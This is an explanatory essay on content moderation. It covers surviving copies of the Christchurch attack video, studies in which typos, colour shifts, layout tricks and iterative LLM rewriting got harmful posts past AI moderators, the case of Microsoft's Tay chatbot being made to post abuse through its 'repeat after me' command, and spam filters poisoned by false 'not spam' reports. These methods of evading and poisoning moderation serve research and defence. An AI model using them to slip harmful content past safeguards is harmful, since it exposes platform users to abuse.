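Between the attack and the end of September 2019, Facebook removed 4.5 million pieces of related content, 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019). This doesn't show that the filter had improved from 80% to 97%, because the new total covered more than copies of the video, and content removed before anyone reported it could already have been online for days.

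NBC News found more than a dozen copies on Facebook in September 2019. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2020) describes eight clips that the campaign group found the following March, a year after the attack. They had apparently been on Facebook since shortly after the shooting. Some looked like recordings of another screen. One was sped up, another was in black and white, and some had added music. Two of the eight carried Facebook's warning about violent or graphic content, so Facebook had apparently detected the violence but either did not recognise the banned video or did not act on it.

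Eight clips are very few compared with 4.5 million removals, but the group counted only the clips its own search found, so eight isn't an estimate of how many remained.

By 2024, Squire had found dozens of copies on X and other platforms, many of them unedited, so disguise was clearly not the only reason that copies survived. Her team reported 13 videos of the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attacks to X. After 17 days, X replied that the videos hadn't broken its rules, then removed 12 of them when her organisation asked for comment. Vimeo took down six reported copies within a day. Months later, the researchers found another ten there, which Vimeo removed within a few days. Its staff were willing to remove the video, but its systems hadn't stopped people from uploading it again.

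This material made up 54% of the links referred to New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs in 2023 and 38% in 2024. The share fell to 32% of 656 links in 2025, according to the department's *92% of violent extremist content removed following DIA intervention, new report shows* (2026).

### How have platforms handled later attacks?

Detecting a live stream faster doesn't necessarily prevent copies, because a single viewer can save a recording. When a gunman attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut the broadcast within two minutes of the first violence. People still re-uploaded the footage widely, as the Counter Extremism Project describes in *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*. eSafety sent removal notices covering eight overseas websites, and four took the material down.

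In other cases, better matching would not have removed the footage, because the platform knew about it and chose to keep it. After a stabbing at a Sydney church in 2024, X blocked the video for users in Australia but left it available elsewhere, according to the regulator's account in the BBC's *X refused to take down video viewed by Southport killer*.

The attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026 is the best-documented recent case. Two teenagers, who cited the Christchurch gunman as a model, killed three men and then died. They streamed the attack over a private video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*, a person on the call appears to have pointed a second phone at the screen so that someone on Discord, a chat platform, could watch, and the Discord viewer recorded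 it. A recording later circulated on gore websites, and users of the messaging service Telegram shared videos of the attack, as Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* (2026) reports.

So even the improved Facebook classifier would have had no public broadcast to examine, and at least one recording had been made by filming another screen. Associated Press' *Teen charged for recording livestream of San Diego mosque shooting* (2026) reports that a 17-year-old girl recorded the stream and spread the attackers' writings, and that prosecutors in North Carolina charged her with murder by aiding and abetting.

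GIFCT started its procedure for attackers' footage the day after the shooting and ended it about 46 hours later. In that time, members added about 110 visually distinct items to the database (GIFCT, 2026). After an attack in Montreal the next month, they added only about six (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026).

Comparing the 110 items with Facebook's 800 variants doesn't show that platforms now contain such videos better. The 110 items include still images and cover only what members found and chose to share. The later footage also began on a private call with a handful of viewers, while the Christchurch video was broadcast publicly. GIFCT's summary doesn't include the number of copies members blocked or missed, so it has no figure to compare with the 20%.

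GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten activations of the shared procedure for attackers' footage in 2026 up to 10 November, compared with two in all of 2025. Some of the increase could be due to the new categories that GIFCT introduced in September 2025.

Some newer material doesn't copy the original images. Squire found recreations of attacks inside building games such as Roblox, with the real audio laid over them. Audio matching could in principle catch these. In October 2026, after reports from outside groups, TikTok removed 37 videos, including recreations of mass shootings in the virtual-reality game Bonelab, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). A new recreation has no earlier images to match, so a platform has to judge what it depicts. This is difficult for the reason Rosen gave in 2019, which is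 that the platform has to tell the recreation apart from thousands of ordinary game videos.

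## Do newer moderation models resist evasion better?

When there is no earlier copy to match, a platform has to judge a post by its content. For text, platforms used to do this with a fairly small classifier trained on labelled comments. The best-known example is Perspective, which Google and its Jigsaw unit launched in early 2017. It gives each comment a "toxicity" score, and they trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated.

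Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's own demonstration page and misspelled the insulting words or inserted punctuation into them. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, although any reader would still have understood the insults. Adding "not" to the original phrases reversed most of the insults but lowered the scores only to 65–84%. The scores seemed to depend more on particular words than on the meaning of the sentence.

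A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tried the same edits on the same phrases in *All You Need is "Love"* and got scores of 38–94%, so Google had evidently improved the model. They then removed the spaces between words and added one friendly word, which brought all nine phrases below 40%, the threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

Nine phrases is a tiny sample, but Gröndahl and colleagues also attacked seven research classifiers using full test sets. Removing the spaces between words completely defeated the classifiers that used whole words, because they processed each sentence as one unknown word. Those that used short runs of characters were less affected. Retraining on altered examples restored most of the accuracy lost to typos and added words, but it didn't help the word-based classifiers with missing spaces.

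One hateful sentence makes a post hateful, however many friendly words surround it. The added words worked because friendly words can offset hateful ones in a classifier that weighs the good against the bad, like the invented spam filter.

Perspective will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Many platforms now use large general-purpose models for moderation. These models were trained on far more text, including plenty of typos and slang, which might make them harder to fool.

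### Simple changes to images

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested three commercial image-moderation services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o, a large model that handles text and images. Amazon and Google disclose too little to show whether their services use similar models.

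The researchers used seven simple changes: three fixed colour changes and four kinds of blur or noise with adjustable strength. They did not tailor any of them to a particular service. The whole study took about 600,000 queries.

The researchers first sent each service 1,000 unaltered pornographic images. OpenAI flagged 912, Amazon 962 and Google 985. They calculated each attack success rate from these flagged images only.

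One of the fixed colour changes succeeded on 43.97% of the flagged images for Amazon (423 images), 8.11% for OpenAI (74) and 6.29% for Google (62). The other two colour changes succeeded on less than 5% of images for every service.

All three services received the same pictures with the same change, and Google and OpenAI still recognised most of them, so the difficulty of the task can't explain Amazon's result. The researchers' settings don't explain it either, since they counted any warning label from Amazon as a flag but required Google to rate an image at least "likely" to be unsafe. Amazon's result looks more like a gap in training or image preparation, which the company could probably fix.

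One test also isn't enough to rank the services. OpenAI did much better than Amazon on the first colour change but worse on another, which evaded OpenAI's service 4.17% of the time and Amazon's 1.77% of the time.

An attacker can always evade moderation by adding enough blur or noise to destroy the picture. The researchers therefore set a minimum score on a standard measure of image similarity, on which identical pictures score 1. With a minimum of 0.6, one type of noise got 46% of images past Amazon, 32% past Google and 30% past OpenAI. Success rates rose as they allowed more damage. With no minimum, another type of noise eventually got every flagged image past OpenAI, but this means little because enough noise makes any picture unrecognisable. The similarity score is also only a rough substitute for testing what people can still recognise.

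Alecci and colleagues compared types of harm only for OpenAI's service, which is free to use. The colour change that had succeeded on 8% of flagged pornographic images succeeded on 21% of flagged memes from a collection built to study hateful content, and on 35% in a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm images. Averaged over all the changes, self-harm images in the mixed set got through most often and violent ones least often.

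These differences may partly reflect the service's initial confidence scores. It had flagged 91% of the pornographic set but only 23% of the mixed set and 12% of the memes. If more of the flagged images in the last two sets were borderline, a small change would have pushed them below the threshold.

The experiment covers only the automated check. A platform may also consider the account's history, compare the upload with known images and send doubtful cases to human reviewers, and any of these steps could stop an image that the service accepts. Someone who uploads dozens of rejected variants may lose their account. The study also didn't run an older classifier on the same images, so it shows that current services have weaknesses but not whether they resist evasion better than older ones.

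### When the evader can try again

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a blocked user revises a post and resubmits it, which a fixed list of changes can't show. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had got past moderation before a user reported it. The posts contained advertising, gambling promotions, abuse, pornography or spam, which their writers had disguised with sound-alike characters, inserted symbols or coded expressions.

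Seven large language models acted as moderators. In the static test, they judged the posts as people had written them. In the repeated test, another language model rewrote the posts and used feedback on which rewrites the moderator rejected, and why, to revise its approach over twelve rounds. It looked for a disguise that would work for a whole group of up to 25 similar posts. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator accepted it and an automatic check found that the harmful meaning was still recognisable.

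| Moderator | Accepted as written | Accepted and still readable after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The static result is fairly encouraging. All of these posts had already evaded moderation on a working platform, and the large models caught 62% of them on average. However, the models' instructions named the category of harm to look for. The test also contained no harmless posts, so rejecting too many posts could not lower a model's score.

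The repeated test exposed weaknesses that the static one had missed. In one group of posts promoting gambling sites, the moderators caught every original post but accepted 86% after rewriting. Across all seven models, pornographic posts were the easiest to disguise (92% accepted) and abusive posts the hardest (63%). Most of the gains in evasion came in the early rounds.

The 80% figure reflects a skilled and persistent evader, and it depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp got 73% of posts past Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, the figure was 40%, barely above the 37% that Gemini accepted without rewriting. GPT-5.5 got only 12% through, mainly because it refused the task or produced harmless text. The rewriting model also received the moderator's reasons for each decision, which many users don't get.

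There is also some doubt about the automatic check on meaning. In a sample of accepted rewrites, human reviewers agreed that 84% of the counted successes were still harmful. They also found harm in 77% of the rewrites that the check had dismissed. If 84% of the counted successes are genuine, the 80% figure falls to about 67%, so Jian and colleagues' conclusion that it is a conservative lower bound seems too strong. Adding back the wrongly dismissed rewrites could raise the figure again, to at most about 82%. That whole range is still far above 38%.

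Transfer attacks also worked here, though less often than attacks on the original target. Among GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, posts rewritten to evade one model got past another 49–55% of the time, compared with 32–37% for the posts before rewriting.

Training on more examples of the usual kind did little to help. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled as harmful or harmless. One improved slightly, accepting 89% of rewrites instead of 92%, and the other two did not improve.

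### Text that people read and models miss

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) disguised short harmful sentences by scattering their words through friendly reviews of hotels, films and other products. They used layout and emphasis to make those words stand out to a reader.

The researchers first checked what people could read. They had 120 participants compare 108 ways of presenting the text, then asked another 250 to find the harmful message in the 21 most promising versions and type it out. In the version that worked best, 92% recognised it.

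They then gave this version to ten automated moderators, with one attempt per message. GPT-4o had flagged 89–100% of the plain harmful sentences, depending on the type of harm, but only 2–4% of the disguised ones. Microsoft's Azure service was the most resistant, but it caught no more than 17% in any category. When the attacker could try up to three versions, detection fell below 1% across the thirteen systems in the full study.

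The human figure is probably too high for everyday reading, because the participants knew they were looking for harmful content. Someone scrolling through reviews might notice odd formatting and move on. But the participants reported harm in only about 3% of texts that contained none, so they weren't just guessing.

Four older-style toxicity classifiers, much smaller than GPT-4o, flagged 15–20% of messages disguised in the same way. The test sets differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that larger or newer models are better at spotting this disguise.

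### What a model processes and what people perceive

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. Colour, size and position on the screen are often lost before the text reaches the model. A person notices the words that stand out on the page and reads them together, but the model receives those words in their original order, separated by the text praising a hotel.

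The earlier attacks exploited a similar gap. A reader can easily correct a typo, but a word-based classifier from 2018 had no entry for the misspelled word. Changing an image's colours alters most of the numbers the model works from but leaves intact the outlines people use to recognise things. Cropping a picture or shifting the pitch of a song causes the same problem for fingerprints.

Showing the model a picture of the post would restore the layout, but models also have trouble reading text in pictures. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,700 images with harmful text that at least two of three annotators could read. They asked each model to transcribe the text and then decide whether the image was safe, so they could distinguish failures to read the text from failures to recognize it as harmful.

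In some cases, the model failed to detect the text. When the words blended into an artificial scene such as a forest, GPT-5 transcribed 0.3% of them and accepted 99.5% of the images. In other cases, the model transcribed the words but did not recognize them as harmful. Some images kept the text legible but broke it up, surrounded it with other text or gave it an innocent setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the harmful text in 64% of these images but accepted 84% of them. Better text recognition would therefore solve only part of the problem.

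Making the model bigger also made little difference. The largest version of the open model Qwen3-VL accepted 90% of the images, and a version with about one-thirtieth as many parameters accepted 92%. Asking the largest version to reason step by step reduced its acceptance rate for the hard-to-see images from 90% to 83%. Li and colleagues chose or made the test images as examples of evasion, so models would do much better on an ordinary sample of harmful images.

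Detecting many of the disguises in EvoHarmBench depends more on knowledge than on vision. To understand a coded advert, a reader has to know the slang or recognise that one character sounds like another. A model can learn these expressions, but users can keep inventing new ones.

### Where newer models have improved

Newer models seem to resist older evasion methods better. Yang and colleagues also tested an established method that makes small character changes. It got 32% of harmful sentences past Perspective, 9% past GPT-4o and 5% past Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

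But those figures include sentences the systems would have missed anyway. Perspective missed 6–38% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the type of harm, while GPT-4o missed at most 11%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from being better at recognising harmful text even when it isn't disguised, and it is hard to tell how much comes from resisting the disguise.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, attacking OpenAI's newer text moderation with the same methods and 120 hateful texts that an earlier study had used against its predecessor. The attack success rate fell by only about 5 percentage points on average. Even this may overstate the progress, because six of the 120 texts had been below the older model's threshold before anyone altered them.

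The improvement was clearer when the attack had to leave the names of the targeted groups unchanged, and the success rate fell by 13 points. This is probably the fairer test, because a text that no longer names its target may no longer be hate speech, so a moderator could be right to accept it.

Becker and colleagues found that simple character edits still succeeded against the newer model on 71% of the texts, or 67% in a fresh sample without the threshold problem. Yang and colleagues found that only about 19% of sentences edited this way got past the same OpenAI service. The two studies used different texts and thresholds, and most attacks in the Becker study needed more than 100 queries per text, so no single figure describes how well the service resists typos.

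Newer models are also better at resisting padding, the tactic of surrounding a harmful chatbot request with harmless text. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), padding fooled six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, at most 5% of the time.

The three main studies can't be combined into one success rate because their samples differ. Alecci and colleagues count only images that a service had first flagged, Jian and colleagues start from posts that had already evaded a platform, and Yang and colleagues include messages that a system would have missed even without disguise. GPT-4o, which appears in two of the studies, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

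Together, the three studies indicate that using a large model doesn't by itself make moderation robust. In each, moderators built on large models accepted material they would normally reject once it had been altered, even though it was still recognisable. Progress is most convincing against familiar disguises such as typos and padding, which developers can anticipate and include in training. It is much weaker when the disguise is unfamiliar or the evader can keep revising. A platform that tests its moderation only on a fixed collection of past evasions will probably overestimate its robustness.

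## What happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and was it poisoned?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut down about 16 hours later, after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Users organised to make Tay offensive, and many of its worst tweets were their own words, which they got it to post with a "repeat after me" command. It is much less clear that Tay learned anything from these users, although people often cite it as an example of data poisoning, in which their abuse taught it to be abusive.

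### The launch and the shutdown

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States with casual chat. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to Tay's website, as quoted by Snopes, its main data source was anonymised public data, and a staff that included improvisational comedians had written some of the material. The website also said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

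The trolling began within hours. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the day from tweets and forum posts. At 11:00 (he doesn't give the time zone), someone started a thread about Tay on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Its users sent Tay provocative messages more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on the "repeat after me" command, which made Tay post whatever the user dictated. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

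Tay stopped tweeting just after midnight. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). That is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to check before they appeared.

On 24 March, Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and gave the press two explanations. In one, which The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reproduces, the company called Tay a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In the other, quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), it blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and didn't mention learning.

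Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised the next day in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took full responsibility but never said what the vulnerability was. His wording could refer simply to Tay talking to the public, but it more strongly suggests a particular flaw, such as the echo command.

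Lee also said that the team had built "a lot of filtering" and had stress-tested Tay. Tay did have some filters, since it gave prepared answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, noted that Microsoft apparently hadn't filtered specific terms such as racist labels. Microsoft seems to have blocked certain topics but not most offensive words.

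### Three ways to get the same tweet

If a troll tells a chatbot that the Moon landing was faked, and the chatbot later posts that sentence, at least three mechanisms could be responsible.

When a troll uses an echo command, the chatbot posts the troll's sentence but stores nothing from the exchange, so the next person who asks about the Moon gets an ordinary answer.

A chatbot that uses stored phrases saves its conversations in a database and searches them for replies. If a troll sends it a sentence about the Moon, and a stranger asks about the Moon an hour later, the chatbot can find the troll's sentence and post it. The troll has changed the text the chatbot searches without changing the model that runs the search.

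With retraining, the developers update the model on the day's conversations, perhaps automatically. This changes the numbers inside the model and makes it more likely to call the landing fake, including in sentences that no troll wrote.

| Mechanism | What the troll changes | What a stranger may see later | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo command | nothing lasting | nothing unusual | remove the command |
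| Stored phrases | the database of replies | copies of the troll's sentences | delete the entries |
| Retraining | the model | new sentences with the same slant | restore an earlier copy of the model |

Only retraining is data poisoning in the strict sense, because it makes the troll's text a training example. Storing phrases is poisoning in a looser sense, because the troll corrupts data that the system relies on and this affects other users, but no model trains on the text. An echo command involves no poisoning, because the chatbot does what it was programmed to do and is unchanged afterwards.

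A single screenshot of an offensive tweet is usually not enough to tell which of these mechanisms produced it. We also need to know whether the abuse affected Tay's later conversations with other people.

### The case for poisoning

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data. Users of 4chan exploited this by repeatedly sending it racist and offensive language through the "repeat after me" command, which skewed the data. Tay then repeated such language to innocent users without being prompted.

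MITRE names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, which gives the entry some weight because Microsoft is the organisation that knows how Tay worked. Microsoft had also helped to create the catalogue's predecessor, which it announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020).

But the entry contains no logs, no description of how or when Tay retrained, and no example of a reply that resulted from the abuse. The predecessor's version, in *Case Studies Page*, also said users had poisoned the training data, but it didn't mention the echo command. It cited only Lee's apology, which doesn't name a mechanism, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

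The Spectrum article states that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and the current ATLAS entry describes this in very similar words. Spectrum's only example is Tay's reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." MITRE now also cites two incident databases, one of which collects press reports from 2016. Those reports give a few more examples, but they don't show where Tay's replies came from either.

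Microsoft's own statements from the time are better evidence. The company said that Tay learned, and Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. But if Tay kept a separate memory for each user, a troll's abuse would mostly have affected Tay's replies to that troll, not its replies to everyone. Lee's apology is ambiguous too. He wrote that Microsoft expected the AI to get better through more interaction, which could mean that Tay learned automatically within hours or that engineers would use the conversations to improve a later version.

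In Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), Dennis Mortensen, an outside expert who ran a company that made a scheduling assistant, offered an informed guess about how Tay worked. Based on Microsoft's earlier work, he thought Tay probably drew on a constantly updated body of text, including "exact conversations" with users. His description fits the reuse of stored phrases better than retraining.

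Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) gives the most suggestive example. A user tweeted to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim in fewer words, without the "probably". Tay may have learned the claim from the user, but the case study doesn't say whether Tay was replying to the same person. If it was, a tendency to agree with the last message could explain the tweet without any learning. The conspiracy theory was also common online long before Tay, so Tay could have picked it up from its original data.

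Later writers have often assumed that Tay learned from its interactions with Twitter users. Neff and Nagy (2016), for example, describe it this way in *Talking to Bots*, but they studied how people viewed the chatbot, not how its software worked.

### The case for the echo command

Thomas initially agreed that this was poisoning. In the first version of his analysis he wrote, much as ATLAS does now, that text dictated through "repeat after me" went into Tay's language system and that Tay could reuse and remix it in later conversations. He then searched for examples of this reuse, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update, writing that Tay appeared to repeat the text only straight after the command.

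He also noted that hours of trolling before anyone found the command had produced plenty of laughs on 4chan but no sign that Tay had changed. This is some evidence against fast learning, though slower learning might not have shown up by then.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, reached a similar conclusion in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. Trolls would screenshot Tay's final message without the command that produced it, which made the tweet look spontaneous. He therefore urged readers to ask for the whole thread whenever someone cited an offensive tweet.

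Ottenheimer called the command a "backdoor", by which he meant a feature that the developers had left unprotected. Nobody has shown that it was a backdoor in the poisoning sense, planted through the training data.

The sceptics' evidence has gaps as well. Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he acknowledged wasn't random, and gave no count of dictated and undictated tweets. The Verge searched the same 96,000 tweets and concluded that "many" of the nastiest were copies, a weaker claim than "almost always". Thomas had no access to Tay's code or test results and warned that he might be wrong.

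Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) is weakest in explaining where Tay's "repeat after me" command came from. It infers that Microsoft used ALICE, an old open-source chatbot library, or a similar one, because ALICE has rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". But in the copies it examined, only "repeat this" made the chatbot echo the user. In response to "repeat after me", one version complained about word games and the other replied with three dots. A programmer could also have written such a simple rule without borrowing it.

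It is still plausible that someone wrote the command by hand. Thomas argued that software built for casual chat wouldn't reliably obey orders, which was a reasonable point in 2016. (It no longer holds, since current language models will repeat text on request without a special rule.)

### The replies nobody dictated

Everyone who looked closely found some offensive replies that users hadn't asked Tay to repeat. The Gervais tweet is the best known. The Verge also found that Tay had called Caitlyn Jenner "a hero" in one tweet and suggested in another that Jenner wasn't a real woman, without being asked to repeat either phrase. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had tweeted "i love feminism now". When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

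These replies show that the echo command wasn't the whole problem. But trolls may not have changed Tay, because its original training data could have produced the same replies.

The blog post *TayAndYou*, published on Smerity.com within days of the shutdown, argues that Tay was "toxic before human contact". It shows that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and it contends that many of the replies that attracted attention were close copies of older text. On this view, Tay may not have learned online at all. The evidence is thin, since the post demonstrates only one match and leaves readers to look for the rest. But the words of that reply fairly clearly came from a tweet that predates the launch, rather than from that day's trolling.

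Thomas saw the Gervais reply as an ordinary mistake by a system that generates sentences from a large body of text. Tay had combined Gervais, Hitler, atheism and totalitarianism in a sentence that was grammatical but made no sense. People had argued about Hitler and atheism online for years, so the original data probably included such material. The remark about Jenner mentioned the "woman of the year" award that *Glamour* magazine had given Jenner in 2015. Tweets with the same complaint almost certainly existed before Tay's launch.

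Tay's answer that the Holocaust "was made up" needn't have come from a Holocaust denier either. The same reply could answer a question about almost any event, and a system that matches stock replies to types of question could produce it by accident.

Tay posted 96,000 tweets, so it could have produced many offensive ones without learning anything from anyone. At a rate of one in a thousand, there would have been 96. At one in ten thousand, there would have been about ten, which is still more than the handful of examples the press kept quoting that users had not dictated. The true rate is unknown, but it was probably higher than in ordinary conversation, because thousands of people were asking Tay provocative questions and sharing the worst answers.

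The contradictory tweets about feminism also fit this explanation. A model that had copied from people with opposing views would sometimes praise feminism and sometimes attack it. If the trolls had retrained Tay, hostile replies should have become more common as the day went on, including in conversations with people who weren't trolling. Nobody has published a count that would show whether they did.

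The echo command clearly produced many of the worst tweets, and Tay's original data probably explains at least some of the others. Poisoning may also have contributed, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it did. If Tay was poisoned, it seems more likely that it stored and reused phrases from its conversations than that it was retrained within the day, mainly because a closely related Microsoft chatbot is known to have reused its own conversations.

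### Which records would settle the question?

Microsoft could answer most of this from its own files, if it kept them. The source code and design documents would show whether users' messages went into a reply database, a training set or neither, and how soon the messages affected Tay's replies.

The most direct test would use two copies of Tay, one from launch and one from shutdown. Researchers could ask both the same ordinary questions many times and compare the shares of offensive answers. If the launch copy linked Gervais to Hitler just as often, the trolls didn't cause that reply. If only the shutdown copy did so, Tay had learned something during the day that led to it. Running the shutdown copy with the launch copy's reply database would then show whether the abuse came from the stored phrases or the model.

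The original training data would help too, since researchers could search it for the tweets that users hadn't dictated. Complete timestamped logs would also help, including private messages and conversations on Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft's deletions removed many of the public threads, and much of what remains is screenshots chosen by people who wanted Tay to look bad.

Thomas quotes a developer who searched another chatbot's logs after it began making racist remarks a day or two after its activation. The developer traced the bot's hostility towards Asians to one abusive user. Months later, the remarks were rarer but hadn't stopped. Thomas included the story to make clear that he believed persistent trolls could poison a chatbot, and doubted only that they had poisoned Tay. The developer's account is an anonymous forum comment, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general, but it describes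 the kind of check that nobody outside Microsoft could make on Tay.

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, lists the Tay incident under "Exposure to toxic content", a label that software assigned. This doesn't contradict MITRE's classification, because the label describes the harm without specifying the cause.

### What XiaoIce suggests about Tay

Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, launched in 2014. Lee wrote that about 40 million people were using it, and that its success had led the company to wonder whether a similar AI would work in a very different culture.

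*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) explains how it produced replies. The system kept a database of paired messages and responses, some from the internet and some from XiaoIce's own chats, which had supplied more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. For each new message, it did the following:

1. A search retrieved up to 400 possible replies from the database.
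2. A neural network, which Microsoft had trained on the same database, wrote up to 20 more.
3. A separate search looked for suitable sentences from public lectures and news articles.
4. A ranking model chose among all the candidates.

By then, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations, so it was reusing stored phrases on a very large scale. In principle, it could have repeated an abusive message from its database word for word, which is the looser kind of contamination. Its neural network trained on the same data, so the same message could also have influenced the network's next version, which would be true data poisoning.

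Microsoft tried to prevent this by removing inappropriate content from the pairs before using them and keeping only replies that suited XiaoIce's personality, that of a reliable and affectionate 18-year-old. If Tay had a similar design and a poorer filter, the trolls could have contaminated Tay. But the paper describes XiaoIce two years after Tay's shutdown, and it doesn't show that Tay stored conversations in the same way. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog who claimed to have worked on Tay called it "a search engine", which would fit this design, but nobody has verified the claim.

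XiaoIce's better record doesn't show what went wrong with Tay either. The two chatbots had different users, languages and platforms, and probably different filters. XiaoIce also had time to collect many ordinary conversations before any particular group of trolls arrived. Tay started with none of its own, so if it stored what people told it, trolls could have supplied a large share of the collection within hours.

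### Tay's return and its successor

Tay came back online by accident on 30 March 2016, while Microsoft was working on it. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. The messages flooded its followers' feeds. Microsoft took it offline again, and Snopes reported that the account was private by the next day. The loop was an ordinary software fault, with no sign that anyone had attacked the chatbot.

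In December 2016, Microsoft released a successor to Tay called Zo, which remained active on social networks until 2019. IEEE Spectrum describes it as a "politically correct" version of Tay. Microsoft designed Zo to shut down conversations about contentious subjects, including politics and religion, and if a user persisted, it could leave the chat with the words "im better than u bye". Avoiding whole subjects reduces the risk from dictated, stored and learned abuse, so the design doesn't show which of the three Microsoft had found in Tay. The design also didn't always work, and Zo once told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent.

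## How do attackers poison systems that learn from users' reports?

Webmail filters learn from their users, though it is unclear whether Tay learned from the people who abused it. When someone presses "report spam" or "not spam", the provider can add the message and its new label to the filter's training data. The next version of the filter then treats similar messages differently in everyone's inbox. A spammer who controls enough accounts can teach the filter to accept spam by marking it "not spam".

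An attacker may need relatively few accounts, because most people rarely report anything. Suppose a spam campaign reaches a million inboxes and one recipient in a thousand reports it. The provider receives 1,000 honest reports, and a spammer with 2,000 accounts can outvote them two to one.

Providers can't solve this by ignoring reports, because fixed rules make too many mistakes. Mark Risher, Yahoo's anti-spam chief, said in Microsoft's *Interview with Yahoo spam chief* that a filter that blocked the word "lottery" might also catch "Campus housing lottery this Friday". Recipients can't always tell what is spam either. *Shades of Gray* quotes a 2010 industry survey in which 57% of people who had opened spam said they did so deliberately because they weren't sure what it was. Honest users therefore make mistakes too, so a provider can't treat every odd report as an attack.

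### The attempts on Gmail

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described spammers who used bots to control large collections of hijacked webmail accounts. The accounts sent spam and also voted "not spam" on the spam they received. These votes led filters to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same addresses for longer.

The best-known target is Gmail. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

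This is good evidence that attackers try to poison filters in use, since Google can see reports that outsiders can't. But Bursztein doesn't say whether any attempts succeeded. He gives no figures for the false reports, the accounts behind them or the spam that got through afterwards, and he doesn't say how many reports reached the training data.

Even if the spammers had skewed one classifier, Gmail might still have blocked most of their mail, because it combined a reputation system, a linear classifier, a neural network and other methods that Google keeps secret. But if several of these methods trained on the same reports, the spammers could have skewed them all at once.

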